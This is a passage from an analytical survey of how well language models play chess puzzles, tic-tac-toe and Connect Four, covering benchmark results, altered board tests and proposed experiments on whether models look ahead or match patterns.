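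Stockfish rated the models roughly level in the opening, but the gap between them grew in the middlegame. Illegal moves also came mostly later. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings help the weaker models early on. But the ranking hardly changed when they started the games from 20 different two-ply openings, so the stronger models weren't just relying on one opening.

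The models also differed widely in how reliably they made legal moves. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Leaving the king in check was a frequent error.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with gpt-5-chat, a version without the long reasoning phase, on finding the first move in each of 900 puzzles. The prompt included the FEN line, a list of the pieces and a list of the legal moves, so misreading the board should have mattered less than in most tests.

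| Puzzles | GPT-5 | gpt-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (100) | 95.0% | 52.0% |
| Intermediate (100) | 84.0% | 39.0% |
| Advanced (100) | 54.0% | 27.0% |
| Expert (100) | 31.0% | 18.0% |
| 20 tactical themes, 25 puzzles each | 85.2% | 41.8% |
| All 900 | 76.7% | 38.3% |

GPT-5 solved about twice as many puzzles at every difficulty level and across themes such as forks and pins. The ratio stayed between about 1.7 and 2.2, whereas one might expect it to grow on harder puzzles if long reasoning mainly let a model calculate further ahead. With 100 puzzles per level, however, a moderate trend could go unnoticed.

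gpt-5-chat wrote an average of 925 tokens per puzzle and GPT-5 wrote 12,193, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning rather than between immediate play and reasoning. The two models may also differ in other ways.

A 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 14,000 tokens per puzzle and solved 14.6%. Tang and colleagues trained a small model, C1-4B, on short explanations of puzzle solutions and then on further puzzles with a reward for the right move. It solved 48.1% with an average of 178 tokens, up from almost none before training, so length alone doesn't explain the results. A version trained to output only the move would show whether the written reasoning contributes to the calculation or whether the network can find the move without it.

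Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a harder test that also encourages reasoning. Models are prompted to work through the problem carefully and, in the current version, can use a million tokens per puzzle. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, every leading model solved less than 40% of its 100 positions. That figure predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6, so it doesn't measure what the newest models can do.

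Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The players who recorded their times averaged two to seven minutes per puzzle. Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, since AI models score 5.4 points lower on it.

The positions would suit a test of immediate answers. Epoch AI generated them by playing six random moves for each side and then having Stockfish continue at varying strengths, so they don't come from published games. It kept positions with a single best move that the player had missed, and removed those where the answer was an obvious capture. A model that relies on natural-looking moves should often fail on such positions. A second run with reasoning switched off would show how much a model's score depends on reasoning.

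## Chess puzzles and altered game histories

In a chess puzzle, the solver must find a winning continuation from a given position. The first move often looks bad until the solver sees what follows. Puzzles therefore test lookahead more directly than whole games, in which a player can do fairly well by choosing natural-looking moves.

### A queen sacrifice in three plies

In the position below, White (capital letters) is to move.

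```
8  r . . . . . . k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . n . . . Q . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . q . . . P P
1  . . . . . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is a knight down but can force checkmate with 1. Qf8+. The queen covers g8 and Black's own pawns stand on g7 and h7, so the king can't move. Black has to take the queen with 1...Rxf8, and 2. Rxf8 is checkmate. Players call this a back-rank mate because the king is trapped on its own first row behind its own pawns. Taking Black's unprotected knight with 1. Qxb4 instead would only even up the material.

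A program that counts material with Shannon's piece values would get this wrong if it looked only one ply ahead, because taking the knight gains three points and Qf8+ gains nothing. At two plies the sacrifice looks even worse, because Black wins the queen. The program finds the mate only when it looks three plies ahead.

A model could recall Qf8+ only if its training data contained this position or a near copy. Learned judgement could produce the move in many more positions, because chess books and websites contain many examples of kings trapped behind their pawns. A model trained on enough of these examples could give the sacrifice a high probability without representing Black's reply.

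If Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7, the king can escape to h7 after 2. Rxf8+, and White has given up a queen for a rook. A player who looks ahead three or four plies will see this and take the knight instead, while one who relies on the position's resemblance to the original may well sacrifice anyway. A model could also avoid the sacrifice because it has learned that an escape square spoils the pattern, so the test isn't perfect, but pairs like this are far more informative than the original puzzle alone.

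### Carlini's puzzle test

Carlini expected puzzles to be the hardest kind of chess for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, assuming it predicts the next word without looking ahead. The model played well only from a full game record, but the Lichess puzzle database, which then held 3.5 million puzzles, gives each position only in FEN. Each entry also links to the source game, so Carlini took roughly 0.1% of the games on Lichess and found the puzzles drawn from them, which yielded several thousand puzzles with complete histories.

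The program gave the model the game record up to the puzzle position and asked for a move. It then played the opponent's reply and asked for the model's next move. A single wrong or illegal move failed the whole puzzle, as it would for a human solver.

This scoring makes long puzzles harder regardless of lookahead, because each extra move is another chance to fail. A model that finds each move 80% of the time, independently, solves 64% of two-move puzzles and 51% of three-move ones. The task also gets easier as the puzzle goes on. Once the opponent has replied to the first move of a mate in two, only a mate in one remains, so the first move is the one that tests lookahead. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) scores the first move separately from the model's whole predicted line. A model that plays the right first move but predicts a faulty continuation may not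 have found the move by looking ahead.

Carlini plotted the success rate for puzzles rated from 400 to 2400. Lichess bases these ratings roughly on how often people solve each puzzle. People fail at long calculations, but they also fail at short ones that start with an unnatural move, so a puzzle's rating doesn't measure how far ahead the solver must look. The success rate should fall as ratings rise whether a player calculates or matches patterns.

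The model solved one puzzle rated 2600 by capturing on e5 with its queen, where a pawn on d6 could apparently take it. Recapturing with the pawn would allow a back-rank mate. In another puzzle, which Carlini considered trivial, the solution was to push a pawn, but the model played 39...h5 instead. A program that searched every line to a fixed depth would be unlikely to solve the difficult puzzle and miss the trivial one. A player who recognises patterns easily might do so, and so might one who looks ahead along only a few lines and happens to skip the important one. Two hand-picked puzzles aren't enough evidence to tell which of these the model resembles.

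The model could also sacrifice badly. In a game it lost to one of Carlini's colleagues, it reached a strong position and then gave up a rook with 21. Rxg5+ for an attack that looked dangerous but failed. Strong human players make this mistake too, usually when they judge an attack by how it looks and calculate too little.

In Carlini's other example, the model answered the joke opening 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 with 2...Ke7. This may have a simpler explanation than a general habit of copying. The model could have been recalling a well-known game in which Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura played this double king move, or the many imitations of that game. Carlini's header named Carlsen as one of the players and gave the result as a draw.

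### One position, two histories

The same chess position can arise from very different games. Carlini used the program proofgame to construct a second legal sequence of moves leading to each puzzle position. These games were absurd. In one, a player lost the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gave the knight away.

The model was only about half as good at the puzzles when they came with absurd game histories. Apart from details such as castling rights and repetitions, the best move in chess depends only on the current position. Conventional engines play accordingly, and Carlini knew of no other chess program whose strength depended on how the position was reached.

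Carlini offers two explanations. The model may treat the strange moves as evidence that the players are weak, and so predict the kind of move a weak player would make. Or the strange moves may stop it from correctly tracking where the pieces are.

Some evidence suggests that the model imitates the players in the game it is given. Its reply to the joke opening suits the game in the prompt but not a player trying to win, and Acher's code showed that the prompt could determine whether a model defended against a mate in one. But the header in Carlini's published examples described two very strong players, so if the model was imitating weak ones, the moves must have influenced it more than the header did.

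There is less evidence for confusion about the position. The same model rarely played an illegal move after Acher's random openings, so a run of random moves doesn't usually make it lose track of the board. But Carlini's substitute games were strange throughout, with promotions and captures that hardly ever occur in real play. The model could have followed the position after Acher's openings and still failed to follow it in Carlini's games.

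An experiment could separate the two. For each puzzle, a researcher would write three histories of equal length that end in the same position with the same castling rights:

| History | If the model imitates weak players | If it loses track of the board |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible game | Normal accuracy | Normal accuracy |
| Obvious blunders, simple routes | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Sound moves, confusing routes | Little change | Accuracy falls |

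The histories with blunders could include a queen moving onto an attacked square, the opponent failing to capture it, and the queen moving back. The histories with confusing routes could have the two knights trade places and the rooks change sides, with an engine confirming that neither side loses anything. The researcher would also test directly whether the model tracks the board, by ending some records with a bare "N" and checking whether the model completes it with a square that a knight can reach. A model that imitates weak players should pass that test. If accuracy fell under both kinds of history, both explanations would be partly right.

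OpenAI has shut down the original model, so the experiment would need another completion model that plays well from game records. The result would affect how to interpret every other puzzle score. If the model was imitating the poor players suggested by the record, it might be able to look ahead but not do so in those games. If it had lost track of where the pieces were, it was solving a different position, and its answers are not evidence about lookahead.

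Irrelevant text can interfere even when the prompt includes the position. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) measured the moves that open models favour immediately after a FEN line and the words "Best move in UCI:". UCI notation gives a move's starting and finishing squares. The 200 test positions were Lichess endgame puzzles rated 500 to 2000. Choosing from shortlists, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the solution first in 24.5% of the positions and Llama-3.1-70B in 28.5%.

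Parfenova had Qwen rank every legal move in 50 of the puzzles. In one version of the test, Qwen ranked the solution among its top three moves 40% of the time. That fell to 22% when Parfenova inserted an explanation written for a different puzzle and left the position unchanged. A solver working from the position would have ignored the extra text.

### Positions that nobody has played

Another way to limit recall is to use positions unlike anything in the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar ones had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The semi-familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side. For the third kind, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

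The models received each position in FEN and had to return a move followed by a short justification. Because the move came first, the justification couldn't influence it. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. Pleiss and colleagues measured how many centipawns each move lost and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The last column gives the average loss on legal moves alone, calculated by subtracting this fixed penalty for illegal moves.

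| Model | Positions | Illegal answers | Average loss | Average loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Familiar | 0.2% | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 136 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Scattered pieces | 51.6% | 729 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Familiar | 2.2% | 35 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Random moves | 17.0% | 434 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scattered pieces | 72.0% | 830 | 392 |

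GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning) showed the same decline. With the scattered pieces, at least 70% of their answers were illegal, and their legal moves were no better than random ones. In one such position, White was in check and needed to play Kb6. GPT-3.5 answered with a pawn promotion and GPT-5 with a knight capture, neither of which addressed the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 responded to the check but wrongly captured a piece, the same move the random player picked.

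Part of Claude's 72% comes from failures to follow the answer format. In 200 of the 500 scattered positions, it began writing out its reasoning despite the instructions and reached the length limit. In the other 300, 54.3% of its answers were illegal.

The scattered positions are also harder. Pieces are under attack all over the board, so a single careless move can cost a queen, and the usual guides, such as pawn structure, are missing. Pleiss and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty on move quality. They put more weight on the illegal answers, because the rules are the same in every position.

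Lookahead would help most in these positions, and the older GPT models show no sign of it. But a model that overlooks a check to its own king has made a mistake before any lookahead could start. The test would be stronger if it gave the position in a form the models read reliably.

The weakness doesn't seem to be built into the transformer design. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a fairly small transformer on chess. It consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles.

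### Rotated, mirrored and relabelled boards

Some changes to a board leave its value the same. Swapping the colours and turning the position upside down gives Black exactly the problem White had. If neither side can castle, the board can also be reflected from left to right, and if there are no pawns either, it can be rotated by 180 degrees. A player who understands the position should judge both versions alike, but one who has memorised how certain strings of text continue may not.

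*Beyond Accuracy* tried all three on six models, five of them with no reasoning phase. The models had to give an evaluation in centipawns rather than a move. Two evaluations counted as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, a generous allowance equal to about the value of a knight.

Every model did poorly on rotation. The best, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent on 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the worst, DeepSeek Chat, on 1.6%. Together, the six models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

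Mirroring lowered consistency much less. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76.0% of mirrored pairs and GPT-5.1 on 73.2%. Rewriting the FEN line as a plain list of pieces and squares hardly affected GPT-5.1, which was consistent on 97.4% of those pairs.

A mirror image keeps each row of the board in its usual place in the FEN line, while a rotation also reverses the order of the rows and usually puts the white king at the far end of the board. The models probably misread the unusual FEN lines of rotated boards. But the rotated positions were already odd because the program had made them by deleting all the pawns, so rotation may not be the only cause of the errors.

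This kind of inconsistency is weak evidence against lookahead. Stockfish searches millions of positions, yet it sometimes scores equivalent positions differently when its search is shallow. Work cited in *Beyond Accuracy* found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. The rotation test does show that a model's grasp of a position can depend heavily on whether the pieces are in their usual places.

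In an older test, from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. A separate question checked that the models had understood the swap. GPT-4 did substantially worse than with the normal arrangement even though it could reason step by step, so writing out the steps didn't remove its reliance on the usual set-up. The test covers only the rules, which a model can apply without looking far ahead.

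### Changing one piece so that the answer changes

The most useful alteration is a small change to the board that makes a different move best, as in the h-pawn example. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) altered Lichess puzzles on a large scale by removing one piece or moving it to a neighbouring square, without touching the squares of the original solution. They then used Stockfish to sort the resulting positions into those where the old move was still clearly best and those where another move was now clearly best.

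They mainly studied image and video generators that learn to draw the next move on a picture of the board. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, on the same million puzzles to give its move directly from a FEN line. They used two simple copying rules as a baseline for recall. One plays the move from the most similar training position, and the other plays the most common move among the 16 most similar positions.

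| Method (one million puzzles) | Puzzles solved | Sacrifices solved | Keeps old move, still best | Keeps old move, no longer best | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.9% | 41.4% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 18.2% |
| Video model | 41.7% | 35.9% | 91.7% | 50.5% | 25.6% |
| Copy the nearest position | 15.3% | 13.8% | 33.1% | 30.4% | 6.0% |
| Copy the majority of 16 | 23.6% | 22.1% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 10.3% |

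These results count only the first move of each puzzle. Qwen solved far more puzzles than either copying rule. Among the puzzles least like anything in its training set, it solved 32.7%, while copying the move from the nearest position solved 6.9%, so it was doing more than looking up similar boards. It also solved puzzles that require a sacrifice as often as other puzzles, which a player guided by material could not do.

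When the change made its old move wrong, however, Qwen still played that move about two-thirds of the time. This was 25 percentage points less often than when the move was still best, whereas the rate for the copying rules barely changed. But a player who checked the line before moving would have dropped many more of those moves. The result looks like learned judgement that takes in most of the board but misses the detail that makes the old move wrong.

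The puzzle training may exaggerate this. Every position Qwen saw in training had a winning tactic, so it learned to play as if there always is one. The new best move also may not require any lookahead. If moving a piece leaves it unprotected, the best move may just be to capture it.

The image model improved considerably with more training. After three million puzzles, it kept a spoiled move only 35.3% of the time and found the new solution 39.5% of the time. It also solved a puzzle with a longer sacrifice similar to the one at the start of this section. White could have taken an undefended rook, but the model offered its queen on f7, offered it again on f8 a move later, and mated with its rook. It chose each move from the current board, without a search program. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that the model acquires the benefit of lookahead in training, though their tests don't establish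 how the network computes its answer.

### A small network that only knows puzzles

Tang's brittleness study tests whether high puzzle scores show that a language model understands chess. It varied the prompts and the training data but kept the positions unchanged. The test set was 300 checkmate puzzles, 100 each of mate in one, two and three moves, for a total of 600 positions in which the solver has to move.

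Tang tested two general base models, two versions of ChessGPT and three versions of KinGPT. ChessGPT is RedPajama further trained on chess games, puzzles and web pages. KinGPT is a tiny network that Tang trained only on positions and best moves. The hint in the table is the number of moves to mate.

| Model | Positions right | Positions right, with hint | Whole puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
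| RedPajama 3B | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9% | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3% | 25.8% | 10.9% |
| KinGPT, engine games | 2.2% | – | 2.1% |
| KinGPT, puzzles | 81.7% | – | 71.9% |
| KinGPT, both | 84.6% | – | 74.5% |

The percentages are midpoints of confidence intervals, so very low scores appear higher than the share of puzzles solved. The two general models' score of 1.1% corresponds to solving none of the 300 puzzles. Most of their answers were not legal moves, so their results don't test lookahead.

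The clearest sign of brittleness is the hint's inconsistent effect. ChessGPT's developers had reported that it raised the base version's accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but on Tang's puzzles the gain was under three percentage points and could easily be chance. Tang suspects that the model is sensitive to puzzle difficulty or the exact wording of the prompt.

The drop from 81.7% to 2.2% between versions of KinGPT comes from an unfair comparison. The puzzle version learned from 13.3 million positions and the engine-game version from about 55,000, which it must have gone through thousands of times and probably memorised. A fair test would use equal numbers of positions from both sources.

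KinGPT has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as ChessGPT, and can only respond to chess positions. It also beat C1-4B, the small reasoning model trained on puzzle explanations, by about 70% to 54% on puzzles from 20 tactical themes. Tang argues from this that pattern-matching largely explains high puzzle scores.

The comparison shows that a small network can get high puzzle scores, but not how KinGPT gets them. It might compute a ply or two ahead, but nobody has examined its internal workings. It might also rely on recall, because Tang removed only exact copies of the test positions from the training data. Razlighi and colleagues found that 763 of their 10,000 test puzzles had a training position that differed on at most four squares. For those puzzles, copying the answer from the training position was right 52.9% of the time. KinGPT's puzzle positions came from the same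 Lichess database, so its training data probably contained near copies too.

### Does a longer solution make the first move harder?

If a model solves chess puzzles by looking ahead, its accuracy on the first move should drop as solutions get longer, and drop sharply once they exceed what the network can compute before it answers. If it recognises patterns, its accuracy should depend more on how common the pattern is than on the length of the solution.

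KinGPT's results fit the second description. It chose the right first move in about 85% of mates in one and 83% of mates in two, although a mate in two requires calculating three plies instead of one. With 100 puzzles of each kind, the difference in scores is well within chance. On puzzles labelled as sacrifices, it scored 56%.

Tang's overall scores don show whether the other models can find longer mates, because they mix positions of different lengths. Every checkmate puzzle ends with a mate in one, so half of the 600 positions are mates in one, a third are mates in two, and a sixth are mates in three. A model that could find only mates in one might still get half the positions right.

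A proper test would compare first moves across solution lengths, using puzzles that are otherwise equally difficult. *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) used the 100 highest-rated mate puzzles at each length from three to eight moves. Choosing only hard puzzles doesn't control for other kinds of difficulty, so the solutions may also differ in how strange they look. Mates also tend to begin with a check or a capture, so a model that always favoured forcing moves would do well at every length.

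### What puzzle accuracy can show

Human masters solve many tactical puzzles at a glance. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, who found that experts quickly recognise meaningful groups of pieces, which guide the moves they analyse. A master who immediately sees a back-rank mate may calculate only to confirm it. A language model that answers correctly at once could be recognising the pattern without calculating to check the move.

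A high puzzle score shows that a model can read the position and find strong moves whose value doesn't show in the material count. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may have misread the FEN line, imitated a weak player or failed to calculate.

Puzzles would test lookahead better if researchers scored them in pairs, one where the familiar sacrifice works and one where a small change refutes it. A model that always sacrifices would get half of the positions right but none of the pairs. Researchers could also make the refuting piece act progressively later in the line, at the third, fifth and then seventh ply. A model can learn to notice a missing pawn next to the king, but it is much less likely to have learned, as a pattern, that a bishop on the far side of the board will matter three moves later.

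## Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

In tic-tac-toe, a short program can prove which move is best and how many plies of lookahead a player needs to find it. Nobody can do this for most chess positions. The program uses minimax, a procedure that plays out every continuation to the end, assuming best play by both sides. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are both solved, meaning that their results under perfect play are known. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright board, usually seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins.

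| Game | Perfect play by both sides | Random legal moves by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Draw | First player wins 58%, second 29%, draws 13% |
| Connect Four | First player wins | First player wins about 56%, second about 44%, draws under 1% |

A model that moves first and beats a random opponent in 58% of its tic-tac-toe games has therefore shown no skill at all.

### Two threats at once

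In the tic-tac-toe position below, X has taken two opposite corners, O has taken the centre, and it is O's turn. The letters on the right label the squares.

```
X . .      A B C
. O .      D E F
. . X      G H I
```

O has no immediate win and no threat to block. Suppose O plays in the corner at C. This threatens to complete the diagonal C-E-G, so X has to block at G. But X now threatens to complete both the left column at D and the bottom row at H. O can block only one of these, so X wins.

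If O plays on an edge, at B, it threatens the middle column, so X blocks at H. This creates only one threat, at G, which O blocks. The remaining moves are also forced. X plays C, O plays F, and X fills the last square for a draw. The other three edges work the same way.

The common tactics in tic-tac-toe need different amounts of lookahead:

| Task | Plies | What the player has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
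| Take a win | 1 | Its own move completes a line |
| Block a win | 2 | Otherwise, the opponent's reply completes a line |
| Create two threats | 3 | The opponent blocks one and the player completes the other |
| Prevent two threats | 4 | The opponent makes two threats, the player blocks one, and the opponent completes the other |

A player can find winning and blocking moves just by spotting two marks in a line with a gap. In the position above, the sensible general rule of preferring squares on more lines gives the wrong answer. A corner lies on three lines and an edge on only two, so a player who follows the rule will choose a corner and lose. A player who picks a free square at random will choose an edge two-thirds of the time.

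Even so, the right answer doesn't prove lookahead, because tic-tac-toe is small and people have written a lot about it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) asked GPT-4 for the best strategy. It recommended opening in a corner and taking the opposite corner if the opponent takes the centre, which leads to this position. A model could have memorised the correct reply from similar advice.

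A player can also avoid losing at tic-tac-toe with a few rules. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with programmed weights that never loses. It ranks simple tactics and has special entries for 80 of the 4,520 unfinished positions.

### Chat models against one another in 2024

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) had seven chat models and a random player compete at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku. Gomoku is five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, and the first player wins with perfect play. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since replaced. The prompt asked for a row and column and forbade any commentary, so the models answered immediately.

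The 2,310 games used three kinds of prompt. One listed the coordinates of each player's marks, another drew the board in letters, and the third attached a picture of it. Topsakal and colleagues disqualified a player that made too many invalid moves. The table counts the tic-tac-toe games between models, leaving out those against the random player:

| Prompt | Games | Draws | Disqualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
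| List | 210 | 21 (10%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Drawing in letters | 210 | 13 (6%) | 12 (6%) |
| Image | 150 | 0 | 66 (44%) |

Two perfect players would have drawn every game. With the list prompt, the models almost always followed the rules, but one side still lost about nine games in ten.

Many of the mistakes were simple. With the list prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a win on 9% of its valid moves and a block on 20%. These percentages include moves where no win or block was available, so it must have missed a larger share of its chances. In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the models generally missed more blocks than wins, as one would expect from players who see one ply ahead but not two.

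The missed blocks may have other causes. The prompt included an instruction to win in as few moves as possible, which may have drawn the models' attention to their own lines. Some missed blocks may also have been harmless or unavoidable, since a player who can win immediately has no need to block, and a player facing two threats can block only one.

The form of the prompt also mattered a lot in Connect Four. When the board was drawn in letters, Topsakal and colleagues disqualified GPT-4 Turbo in about 83% of its games as first player and 69% as second. Its games averaged 23.4 moves, of which 13.5 were invalid. Invalid moves were rare with the list prompt, so most of these failures came from misreading the drawing or answering in the wrong form.

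### Winning without watching the opponent

Carvalho and colleagues also required immediate answers. In their ChildPlay benchmark, four OpenAI chat models always moved first against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The prompt allowed only the coordinates of a move, and an illegal move lost the game. The table gives each model's win rate at its best temperature, along with four reference players:

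| First player | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 80% |
| Random legal moves | 58% | about 56% |
| Fills one chosen line and ignores the opponent | 62.5% | – |
| Always uses the same column | – | about 80% |
| Minimax | 99.6% | – |

The figures for the two fixed plans come from probability. In tic-tac-toe, a player who picks a line and fills it square by square wins if the opponent's first move misses the two remaining squares and its second misses the last one. The chance of this is 6/8 × 5/6, or 62.5%. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4o mini did better.

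In Connect Four, a player who drops every disc into the same column gets four in a row unless the opponent drops a disc there before the fourth. A random opponent picks that column on one turn in seven, so the first attempt succeeds with probability (6/7)<sup>3</sup>, or 63%. ChildPlay's board is seven rows high by default, one more than usual, which often leaves room for a second attempt after an early interruption. With both attempts, the player wins about 80% of games. In the rest, the player eventually tries to use a full column and loses.

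At their best settings, GPT-4 and GPT-4o won 80% of their Connect Four games and lost 20%. Carvalho and colleagues plotted heatmaps of each player's moves and report that the models tended to choose the middle column even when it was full. The link between this pattern and the win rate could be partly a coincidence, but a player could get these results without planning ahead or even looking at the opponent's discs.

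The heatmaps suggest a similar pattern in tic-tac-toe. The models tended to open in the centre, and GPT-3.5 kept playing in the middle row even when the square it chose was taken. At temperature 0, the models play the same way every time, so a repeated mistake can lose most of the games in a match. GPT-4o mini won only 10% of its games at temperature 0 and about 60% at higher temperatures.

GPT-4o's 92% in tic-tac-toe is well above what a fixed sequence of moves would achieve, so it must have responded to the opponent's marks. It could have scored this well just by taking immediate wins and blocking immediate threats, because a random opponent rarely sets up anything more complicated.

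### Perfect opponents

A perfect opponent is a harder test because it exploits every losing mistake. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) played models against programs that solve tic-tac-toe and Connect Four exactly. They prompted the models to reason step by step rather than answer immediately, listed the legal moves and allowed up to ten retries.

In tic-tac-toe, o1-preview drew 90% of its games, o1 drew 70%, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drew 60%. GPT-4o lost every game, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew only 10%. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten games per model. With so few games, a true draw rate between about 25% and 90% could produce an observed rate of 60%.

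Every model lost every Connect Four game, though no player can avoid losing to a perfect opponent who moves first. The models often chose good moves. For example, 84% of GPT-4o's moves were among the solver's top three. But a player never has more than seven moves to choose from, and a single mistake is enough to lose.

Yao and colleagues also rated the models on their own scale, which started every player at 1000. Human players reached 1415 in tic-tac-toe and 1692 in Connect Four, compared with 1263 and 1377 for o1-preview, the best model.

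Their counts of illegal moves are odd in a revealing way. The published table labels the rates as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions. Mistral's figure for chess games lost through illegal moves is 0.962, and 0.962% of a few dozen games would be less than one game. Converted to percentages, the rates of illegal moves per turn are:

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
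| Llama 3 70B | 40.6% | 26.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.3% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1% | 3.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| o1-preview | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama 3 made illegal moves about nine times as often in tic-tac-toe as in chess, although the only restriction in tic-tac-toe is that the square must be free, and the prompt listed the free squares. Yao and colleagues suspect that giving a row and a column is harder for models than giving the single column number used in Connect Four. This can't explain why some models did better in chess than in tic-tac-toe, which may be because chess notation is familiar to them.

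By 2026 the best reasoning models had almost mastered tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý tested them at high reasoning effort in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026). Against a perfect opponent, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and GLM-5.2 drew 91.

In Connect Four, the same three models won every game against a random opponent but lost all ten against a program that judged its moves by playing 5,000 simulated games. They lasted about ten of their own moves on average, whereas a game played perfectly by both sides ends on the 41st move, counting both players' moves. Even with long written reasoning, these models couldn't look ahead well enough to get past the opening. Newer models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4 may do better.

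*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, which is similar to Connect Four except that pieces don't fall. It reconstructed the lines of play that 14 of the models considered in their written reasoning, and described the planning as short-sighted.

### Invented games

If models win small games by recalling strategy, they should do worse at games that nobody has written about. A 2025 tournament tested this with three familiar games (chess, Go on a small board and Connect Four) and three new games that the organiser designed to resemble them. The players were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a random player, and a team of the organiser's friends and family. Each player faced every other player once at each game, so the highest possible score was 15 points for the familiar games and 15 for the new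 ones.

| Player | Connect Four (of 5) | Three familiar games | Three invented games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| People | 4 | 14 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Random player | 0 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-5 did as well at the invented games as at the familiar ones, and GPT-4.1 did much better at the invented ones. This surprised the organiser, who had expected memorised strategy to help with the familiar games. GPT-5 often took minutes to move, so it was reasoning before it answered. It isn't clear whether the other models wrote any reasoning.

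The organiser's main theory was that newer models had improved at simple calculation but much less at the deeper thinking that complex games require. People beat GPT-5 at chess and at the new game invented as its counterpart, but lost to it at Connect Four and the simplest new game. One reader replied that the models were clearly improving at the complex games too. The organiser answered that the theory predicted a smaller improvement in complex games than in simple ones, and that the data mildly supported this.

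These results may not provide even mild support, because each player had only five games of each kind, so each game counted for 20 percentage points of a player's score. GPT-4.1 scored one point at Connect Four and four at the similar invented game, but five games are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The human players were beginners and were playing the new games for the first time.

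The organiser also played chess against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and won easily, despite a Chess.com rating of only about 800. The model moved its rook back and forth while losing pieces, both in the organiser's program and in someone else's. This conflicts with Acher's estimate that the model's rating was 1750, unless the prompts didn't elicit the skill it showed when continuing a game record.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

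Rada and Lisý kept the game the same but changed how it looked. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the numbers fit into a grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

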